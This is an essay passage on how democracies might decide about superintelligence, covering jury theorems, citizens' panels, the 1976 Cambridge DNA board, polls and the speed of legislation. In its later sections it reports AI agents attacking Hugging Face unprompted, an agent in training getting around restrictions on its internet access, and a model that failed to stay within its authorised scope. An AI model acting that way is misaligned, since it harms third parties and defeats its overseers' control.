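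The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the general result that as a group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the shared facts point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

This limit applies to experts too. Much of the evidence about the most advanced AI comes from the companies that build it, and a hundred professors who read METR's redacted report on Anthropic all miss whatever it leaves out. Adding independent sources of evidence would help more than choosing different judges. Suppose the public has three independent sources, each misleading 30% of the time, and a third of voters follow each one. The majority is right whenever at least two sources are right, which happens 78% of the time. With nine such sources and voters split evenly among them, the majority is right 90% of the time.

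The theorem also requires a question whose correct answer exists before anyone votes, such as whether a certain model will resist being switched off. Philosophers disagree about whether such an answer exists when the question is whether people should accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for curing most cancers.

### Diversity and experiment

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) for including as many people as possible in decisions, because nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking will help. She draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which people search together for the best solution to a hard problem. In the model, the most able individuals tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same place. A group picked at random can do better, because when one member gets stuck, another may see what to try next.

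Deep uncertainty strengthens this argument in one respect, because a prison officer and a software engineer will imagine different ways for an AI system to go wrong, and a list of possible futures should include both. But in the Hong and Page model everyone recognises a better solution once somebody points it out. People may not be able to recognise a better plan for controlling superintelligence, since a good plan and a bad one could look equally sensible until someone tried them. So diversity helps more with finding possible dangers and objections than with choosing a policy.

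The American philosopher John Dewey thought citizens could contribute without predicting anything. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he compared them to the wearer of a shoe, who knows where it pinches even if only a shoemaker can fix it. Elizabeth Anderson developed this idea in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), which treats laws as experiments. Voters, protesters and journalists report how a law is working, and the government changes it in response. One of her examples is community forestry in India and Nepal, where groups run by men closed forests to let them regrow. Women, who gathered most of the firewood, had little say, and many had to break the rules to cook. The groups could have written better rules if they had listened to the women.

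Dewey and Anderson's argument works well for much of what AI will do. Parents will notice if an AI tutor stops their children from learning to write, and a school board can drop it. But people can't learn from a mistake that leaves them unable to act, and a country that loses control of a superintelligence may not get to try again. The argument gives citizens little help in deciding whether to take an irreversible step, though it gives them a strong reason to prefer steps they can undo.

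### Two sceptics

The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *The Phantom Public* (1925) that no one, himself included, could follow public affairs closely enough to direct them. In his view, insiders have to govern, and the public can only support or replace them. He also thought an audience rarely learns the truth from a debate but can often tell who is arguing for their own interests, for example by noticing who resists an inquiry.

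Lippmann's modest view of what citizens can judge is still useful when outcomes are unprecedented. A voter can't check how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic, but can notice that the company decided which evidence to hide. The company may have good reasons to keep some secrets from competitors and spies, so this is weak evidence against it, but a stronger reason for somebody independent to see the redacted parts.

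The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that ignorant voters impose risks on everyone else, and he considers forms of epistocracy, in which better-informed citizens have more political power, such as extra votes for people who pass a test. Brennan is right that voters have little reason to study AI policy, since one vote almost never decides an election.

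His remedy works only if someone can identify the people who would judge better. An exam can test whether people know which party controls the Senate, but it can't show who will be right about superintelligence, and the forecasters' record so far doesn't show it either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund argues that nobody can establish competence beyond reasonable doubt, so the people excluded could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. This objection is stronger for superintelligence than for ordinary politics. An exam on AI would also give more votes to people whose jobs and shares depend on the industry.

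### What voters reward

Even voters who can judge policy well can influence it badly if they reward politicians for the wrong things. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied how Americans respond to spending on natural disasters. For about 3,100 counties, they combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. Their main analysis compares changes within counties over time and accounts for national swings, disaster damage and the previous vote.

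If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. On average, the party gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although each dollar of it reduced disaster damage by about $7 in one election cycle and $15 in the long run. The $7 estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly $1.60 to $13), but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

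Simple short-sightedness doesn't seem to explain this, because voters didn't reward preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term either. They rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not shared relief such as clearing debris. But voting figures can't show what people were thinking. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study in which Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor concluded that voters are more interested in funding preparedness than legislators assume. Both findings could be right if people support preparedness when asked about it but don't notice it when they vote.

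If an AI safety agency prevents an attack on a hospital, voters see nothing, just as they don't see the damage a flood wall prevents. They would certainly notice a cheque for workers who had lost their jobs to AI, so politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to spend too little on prevention, however well citizens understand the danger. A citizens' panel, a group chosen by lot to hear evidence and give recommendations, could partly correct this by reporting before an election on whether the government had prepared.

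### Facts for experts and values for citizens

One common proposal is that experts estimate the risks and benefits, and citizens decide which risks are acceptable. This fits the earlier point that expertise gives nobody special authority over values. This division works well for decisions like how high to build a flood wall, where engineers largely agree on how often a wall of a given height will fail, and residents can decide how much to pay for a higher one.

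Experts don't agree on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose citizens decide to accept at most a 1% chance, but a third of the experts put it at 0.1%, a third at 2% and a third at 20%. The project would be acceptable only by the first group's estimate, so someone still has to decide whose estimate counts. Citizens could decide that too, for example by requiring a halt if at least a quarter of independent experts put the chance above 1%. This is a rule about the burden of proof, and citizens can choose one without knowing which experts are right.

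Experts also make value judgements when they establish facts. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If an AI model passes 100 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be good enough for a model that writes birthday cards but not for one that controls a power grid. An engineer who calls the second model "safe" has made a decision that belongs partly to the people who use the electricity.

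Citizens also sometimes know things that experts don't. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Scientists expected the problem to last about three weeks, but they had relied on knowledge of clay soils, and the hills' peaty soil behaved differently. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that officials had ignored what farmers knew about the land and how sheep graze. Similarly, a nurse may know better than an AI company whether tired colleagues check the advice its model gives them.

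A strict division between facts and values therefore fails, but a looser one can work. Experts can report the range of their estimates, including minority views. Citizens can question the experts and then decide which losses to risk and who has to prove what.

### How lay bodies have handled disputed technology

From 1987 Denmark held consensus conferences, in which about 15 lay people prepared over two weekends, questioned experts in public and wrote a report. After the 1987 conference on gene technology, the Danish parliament declined to fund work on genetically engineered animals in its new biotechnology programme. The panel's report was only advice, which elected politicians could use or ignore.

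Britain's *GM Nation?* debate in 2003 shows why the choice of participants matters. Anyone could attend the meetings on genetically modified crops and send in a form, and most of the roughly 37,000 forms were hostile. The organisers also held discussions with 77 people recruited to better reflect the general public. This group was less hostile at first, though its members became more worried about the risks as they learned more. If the government had counted only the forms, it would have mistaken the views of people who already cared a lot about the issue for the views of the country.

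### The Cambridge board

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents to judge a dispute among leading biologists over recombinant DNA research, which combines DNA from different organisms. Biologists had briefly suspended these experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safety rules. *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) notes that scholars have long criticised that meeting as scientists regulating themselves behind closed doors.

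Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the research. Some residents, and some Harvard scientists, feared that a dangerous new organism could escape. The city council held two hearings before overflowing crowds, on 23 June and 7 July 1976. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that at the second hearing the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. Federal guidelines allowed these experiments only in laboratories with the two highest levels of containment, P3 and P4. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the question.

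In his letter of 6 August to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the board's members. Some people had suggested a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. He rejected this because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of scientists. He rejected that too, because the scientists' disagreement was the reason for having a board, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find experts who hadn't already made up their minds.

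Sullivan instead approached residents from different backgrounds and parts of the city. They included a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked with a hospital's board, and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, became the board's chairman. None of the members had experience of biological research, according to Cambridge Day. Sullivan picked them himself, so the board was not a random sample, and several had held public office or worked in health care.

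Sullivan asked the board only whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. The board could hire scientific consultants with his approval, ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans, and take questions from the public. Its members worked like a jury and heard arguments from both sides. On 21 December they sent the city's health commissioner their report, which made a unanimous recommendation.

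The board recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra precautions. The most important required all experiments in P3 laboratories to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald, a Harvard scientist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard scientist who supported it, was also impressed, although he thought the rule about bacteria was strict enough for the more dangerous P4 experiments. Hayes replied that the rule added one more safeguard without much trouble for the researchers.

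The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, still wanted to ban the research. On 7 February 1977 the council rejected his proposal and then adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci voted with the others but filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to write safety manuals, try to detect whether the bacteria had infected their workers, and report unusual illnesses. The university committees that supervised the research had to include a member of the community. The law prohibited any experiment that needed stronger containment than the board had approved. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would inspect the laboratories, and a violation could bring a fine of $200 a day or closure.

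The decision caused a delay, which The Economist's *One city's concern* put at seven months. The last part of it hardly affected Harvard, whose new laboratory would not be ready until May or June, but some of MIT's laboratories were ready to start. In the long run, the ordinance doesn't seem to have driven scientists away. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call it the most restrictive in the country and argue that it created an unexpectedly friendly business environment that helped anchor the biotechnology industry there. The presence of Harvard and MIT must also have helped, so one city's success can't show that strict rules attract companies.

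The council could also revise its earlier decisions. In 1981 it debated amendments covering private companies, and one councillor asked why the city should pay for "the profits of private industry", The Harvard Crimson reported. One amendment required laboratories to be completely free of rodents and insects, and Hayes objected that nobody could eliminate every insect. City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) still tied local research to the federal guidelines and any later changes in them.

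The board's success is good evidence that lay people can understand a technical dispute if they have several months, access to documents and experts who have to answer their questions. It is weaker evidence that they can tell which scientists are right. Cambridge Day says the supporters had the more polished argument as well as the better data, and polish alone can persuade a jury. The board also didn't need to settle the dispute, because it found precautions that made the research safer if the critics were right and added little burden if they were wrong.

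Superintelligence may not allow such an easy compromise. Cambridge could inspect every laboratory within its borders and close any that broke the rules, but the councillor Barbara Ackerman warned that scientists who couldn't do the research in their laboratories would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. A national citizens' panel on AI would face the same problem, because foreign companies could do the work its country restricted, and an error could be much harder to correct.

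### Citizens' panels on AI

More recent panels have dealt with AI directly. They differ in who organised them and in what anyone had to do with the results.

| Exercise | Participants | Topic | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's online assembly, March 2024 | About 450 people, recruited through 200,000 random text messages | Online fraud and false information made with AI | In July 2024 Taiwan passed a law that includes identity checks on online advertisers |
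| Belgium's citizens' panel, February–April 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot, who met over three weekends | AI in the European Union | Nine messages to policymakers, with no binding force |
| Meta's Community Forum, results in April 2024 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How AI chatbots should behave | Meta decided what to do with the results |

Taiwan's assembly had the clearest effect. The digital ministry recruited participants who resembled the population, and they talked online in groups of about ten. They strongly supported requiring platforms to check who was paying for advertisements, because criminals were using fake videos of famous people to promote bogus investments. Elected legislators then voted to turn this advice into law. The assembly probably wasn't the only reason the law passed, since fraud was already a major public concern. The harm was also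 familiar and the remedy easy to reverse, so this was a much easier case than superintelligence.

The Meta forum was a deliberative poll, a method that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped develop. Researchers survey a representative sample, give the participants balanced information, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. After the Meta discussions, more participants thought AI was having a positive effect. Majorities also accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. The change in opinion shows that the discussion affected people's views, but not that their later views were more accurate. Meta, which sells AI products, also chose the topic.

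None of these exercises gave participants a vote on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles should go into a model's constitution, the document that describes the values a developer trains the model to follow. The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and location. They voted online on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

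Researchers combined the widely supported statements into a "public" constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public version showed less bias in tests covering nine social characteristics. In 2024 Anthropic added a disability rights principle from this exercise to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

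So the public did influence a real product, and the experiment suggests that listening to people needn't make a model less capable. But the participants didn't hear evidence or debate each other before voting, and Anthropic decided what to ask and which results to use. Lovely's objection applies here too, since nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should build more powerful models.

### A council for AI constitutions

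Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, wants to give citizens a say that companies couldn't ignore. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country. They would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. Their main task would be to choose three constitutions from a pool, without writing any themselves. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who collected at least 100,000 electronic signatures could submit candidates.

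CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, would check the candidates, examine how models trained on each one perform and recommend changes if advances in AI capabilities made them inadequate. A company that wanted to sell a model to the federal government would have to train it on one of the three. Other companies could ignore the council, but Frazier expects few to give up government contracts and thinks private customers would come to prefer the approved models too.

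This would give the public more power than Anthropic's consultation did, because rejecting the result would cost a company money. Random selection would also make it harder for a lobby to fill the council with its supporters. Frazier argues that new methods make regular public deliberation practical, and mentions Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", an AI system that helps groups find statements they can agree on. The machine could save a council time, but letting AI companies supply the mediator in a debate about how to control them would be risky.

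The briefing is a weak point. Experts in government and industry would prepare the material, and CAISI would probably check it. If all 100 members learn about AI from the same incomplete evidence, the limit described by the jury theorem applies to them whatever their backgrounds. Congress could reduce the problem by letting critics of the industry prepare some of the material and by giving the council money to hire its own advisers, as Cambridge's board could.

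Companies could also choose the least demanding of the three constitutions. If two had strict rules against helping with surveillance and the third had loose ones, a company could use the third to win contracts, and the council's work on the other two would make little difference. Even a good constitution doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though Frazier thinks constitutions are very effective. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though nobody had asked them to.

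Of the four tests, the council would do best on revisability, since each new council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions. If Congress created it by statute, elected representatives would also have authorised it. Accountability would be weaker because voters couldn't dismiss the members, although Congress could abolish the council. The council would choose how models behave but would have no say over whether a company may build a more powerful one.

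### Polls and public buy-in

Polls have asked about superintelligence itself.

- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or thought nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.
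- YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, another campaign group. It found that 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.
- Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

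With a random sample of 2,000 people, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, so chance alone can't explain the majority in the American survey. The wording matters more, because the 64% includes both people who would allow superintelligence once it was proven safe and people who would never allow it, and these groups would want different laws. "Proven safe" also doesn't specify how much proof is enough. Gallup's result is more informative because its question mentions slower development as a drawback, but the question isn't about superintelligence. None of these surveys included a choice between a ban and a specific loss, such as a ten-year delay to a cancer treatment. They also predate the attack on Hugging Face and the release of GPT-6 Astra, so opinion may have changed.

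The Future of Life Institute published its survey shortly before it released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign the statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

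The statement uses a version of the division between facts and values. Scientists would judge safety, the public would judge whether it wants the result, and either could keep the ban in place. Under deep uncertainty, scientists may not reach a consensus for decades, if ever, and supporters of the ban would probably see that as a reason to keep it. The buy-in condition covers the possibility that even a perfectly safe superintelligence could change society in ways people don't want. But the statement doesn't define buy-in. It could mean 51% in a poll, two-thirds in a referendum, or an act of Congress, and it could refer to Americans or to everyone alive.

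A poll can show that a politician is wrong to claim that the public wants a race to superintelligence. It can also show legislators that a bill would be popular, or lead them to hold hearings. But respondents don't know that they are making a decision, usually haven't heard the arguments and don't have to consider how anyone would enforce the result. The pollster chooses the question, and voters can't remove the pollster. A poll in which 64% oppose superintelligence therefore doesn't authorise a ban, and the same level of support wouldn't authorise a company to build it.

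Supporters of the statement want public buy-in before anyone lifts the ban, but imposing the ban needs authorisation too. A legislature could provide it by passing a law that defines superintelligence, assigns responsibility for enforcing the ban and sets out how to end it. The law could require a citizens' panel to hear the competing experts in public and publish its recommendations, including any minority report, before a recorded vote in both chambers. Voters could then judge a specific decision and would know which representatives had made it.

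## Whether elected institutions can act fast enough

Hearings, a citizens' panel and a recorded vote in two chambers take months at best. Sceptics argue that the transition may not leave democracies that much time, because AI improves faster than legislatures can pass laws.

### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the last of the law's main duties will take effect in August 2028, more than seven years later.

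| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | The European Parliament and national governments agree on the text |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI begin |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants (originally August 2026) |
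| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into products such as toys (originally August 2027) |

Some of this delay was useful. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. The Parliament and the governments were still negotiating then, so they could add such rules before the Act passed. If they had finished in a year, they would have had to amend the Act almost at once. The recent postponement of the high-risk duties, to wait for technical standards, is harder to defend, and legislators took about eight months to agree on it.

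Congress has passed no law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which it passed in 2025, covers only intimate images published without consent, including AI-made fakes. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that several bills were circulating in early December, but lawmakers hadn't agreed on the bills' core ideas, on whether federal rules should override state laws, or on whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI.

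By comparison, recent estimates put the doubling time of METR's time horizon for AI models at close to four months. At four months per doubling, it would double nine times in three years, growing by a factor of 512. On this trend, models that now finish tasks that take a person 40 hours would by then finish tasks that take about ten working years.

That doesn't mean society would change 512 times as fast, because the time horizon measures only the length of tasks, mostly in software. METR's estimates rose at least 240-fold, from about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for a model METR evaluated three years later. The American economy grew by less than a tenth over the same period. But this growth in time horizons still matters to legislators, because a test they write into a bill may be far too easy by the time the law applies.

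### Decades of progress in a few years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The number of human scientists grows slowly, but companies could run millions of copies of an AI system that did the same work. Human institutions would not speed up as much.

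In 2026, Gultasli interviewed Tom Davidson, another Forethought researcher, for *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. Davidson put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at about 50%, and thought it could produce ten years of AI progress in one. He suggested imagining the crises of the last century with governments that were effectively ten times slower. President Kennedy had 13 days to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, and at that pace he would have had about 31 hours. In the time the AI Act took, AI would make more than 70 years of progress at the old rate.

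*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how recursive self-improvement could do this without new computer chips. Whether the process accelerates or fades depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the total doubles in the first 12 months. In the simplest version of the model, each later doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, the next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, they take about 15 and 18 months, and progress slows down. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, though these are very uncertain. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten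 times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

### What could slow it down

Several things could get in the way. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and training a large model can take three months or more. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

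1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

If AI makes 90% of a project 100 times faster, the whole project is only about nine times faster. If it does the same for half of the project, the whole is about twice as fast.

The evidence on these bottlenecks is thin. Chan and colleagues report that software alone probably couldn't cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, but nobody knows whether they do. Davidson thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that bottlenecks will stop the process.

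Outside AI research, progress depends more on the physical world and on institutions. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, puts the typical time for a candidate drug to pass through the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years. Even if an AI designed a cure in an afternoon, patients would still wait years for it. Amodei wants regulators to prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. Legislatures write the rules for drug approval, so they can partly decide how fast this kind of change happens.

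Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses adopt new tools slowly, which is also a good reason to expect more time than the 512 suggests, though more for some problems than for others. If hospitals are slow to buy AI systems, patients will wait longer for the benefits and staff will keep their jobs longer. But slow adoption offers no protection from a model that a company uses only to build its next model. Davidson thinks companies may keep their best systems for this purpose, so that a few hundred or a few thousand people control them while everyone else remains largely unaware.

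### The evidence from 2026

The strongest recent evidence for acceleration comes from AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also says AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

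These are large changes, but a company can write much more code without making much more progress. Anthropic also chose the measures itself and used its own models to rate the work. METR's estimate that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast is a more direct measure of progress, and is well short of ten times. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. They conclude that the productivity gains hadn't reached the level needed for an explosion, but were probably approaching it.

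Their co-authors include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have billions of dollars staked on such expectations, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who don't work for either company. The evidence supports preparing for much faster progress, but it doesn't show that this has already begun. If progress were twice as fast as before, a three-year legislative process would span six years of progress at the old rate, which is a serious problem but more manageable than thirty.

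### Laws passed in a hurry

Legislatures can act very quickly when their members are frightened. Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after them. In March 2020 Congress passed $2.2 trillion of pandemic relief, with a Senate vote of 96 to 0, and President Trump signed it 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

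The PATRIOT Act shows the risk of legislating in a hurry. A House committee unanimously approved one version of the bill, but the leadership replaced it with another, and members voted on the new text within hours. The government later used one section of the Act to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only in 2013. An official oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, more than 13 years after passing the law.

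The tax authority sent pandemic relief to households within weeks, and a broad official measure of poverty fell that year despite the recession. But the economist David Autor and his colleagues estimated that only 23% to 34% of the money lent to small businesses to protect jobs went to workers who would otherwise have lost theirs. The government also sent about $1.4 billion to dead people. These mistakes were easier to bear than a surveillance programme because wasted money doesn't give anyone lasting power over citizens.

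Even a little scrutiny can improve emergency legislation. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft bill that requested $700 billion to rescue the banks and would have stopped courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Congress passed the rescue within two weeks, but it first added an oversight panel and a special inspector general and arranged to release the money in stages. A legislature rushing to respond to AI could similarly add an expiry date, court review and an independent investigator to whatever the executive requested.

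So elected institutions can act in weeks, but in all three cases they were responding to a disaster that everyone could see, and they mostly used existing agencies. Nearly five months after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Congress had still passed no law in response. If the only clear warning comes after a system has escaped control, a law passed 16 days later may be useless.

### Legislating in advance

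A legislature can do its slow work early by approving responses, and the conditions that trigger them, before they are needed. Chan and colleagues recommend this because they expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking. They want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, so that governments can detect the start of an explosion. They also want governments to prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

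The main risk of legislating early is preparing for the wrong danger. Amodei says Anthropic supported only transparency laws at first because, in 2023 and 2024, it feared that stricter rules would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. Under his proposal, independent testers would assess the most advanced models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei accepts that slow lawmaking is often good, because governments have grave powers, but he worries that current policy is at least a year behind.

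The FRONTIER Act, the larger bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted, could include such rules. The June version would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected at a debate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Three years is also long enough for the nine doublings in the earlier calculation. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes at the time, and she may proceed without him.

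Voters responded to AI faster than Congress did. In an exit poll for the November elections, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Democrats won control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they will need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member votes.

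This suggests that disagreement is a bigger obstacle than procedure. Congress can pass $2.2 trillion of spending in weeks, but it can take years over a bill when its members or the president disagree. Advance legislation only helps if they agree on something to enact before the emergency, though they don't have to agree on how likely the emergency is.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that could help with smaller emergencies. When an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises it, the members plan to assess the causes quickly and inform Congress's response, but the caucus can't order a company to give it evidence.

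### Using AI to speed up government

Davidson hopes that AI can help democracies act faster without taking decisions away from them. He imagines two governments explaining their military, economic and political limits to AI systems, which then explore thousands of possible arms agreements. The systems could propose a deal within a day, and human leaders would decide whether to accept it.

In 2025 Scotland's government used a British AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures. The British government reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. Such tools could also help a small legislative staff compare a 300-page bill with existing law, or check whether a company's safety report has changed since last year.

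Bottlenecks limit parliaments as well as laboratories. Suppose drafting and analysis take 30% of the time a bill needs, and negotiation, hearings and waiting take the rest. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only about 1.4 times faster. AI mediators might shorten the negotiations too, as Davidson hopes, but they won't help much if legislators understand each other and still disagree about whether to accept the risk.

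Legislators could also come to depend on advice they have no time to check, perhaps from a model made by a company they are trying to regulate. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI tools that strengthen checks between their branches, and give citizens and civil society timely access to systems that can help them detect and contest abuses. A legislature could require advice from at least two models, each from a different supplier, and publish the instructions it gave them. That would reduce the risk of one company influencing the advice, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

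### Slowing AI down

People could slow AI development instead of making governments faster. In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it called for international coordination to build tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. It didn't demand an immediate slowdown. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI agreed that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

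Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic promised to take the first step by itself. Altman said OpenAI would match that promise, and Elon Musk, who runs a competitor, posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

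On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some pre-release training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These pauses show that a company can stop work within days of an incident, but OpenAI also decides when to resume.

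Trump has consistently opposed a slowdown. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said people had to be careful with superintelligence but rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general.) An executive order also rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

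The White House Accord that he and six companies signed on 29 September covers safety controls but doesn't limit how fast companies can train models. At the follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, CNA reports. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet these deadlines, outsiders may get better warnings.

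Trump and President Xi Jinping of China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the arrangement a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. After the leaders met in Shenzhen that month, he said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, VOA reports, so it will be hard to hold either of them to it.

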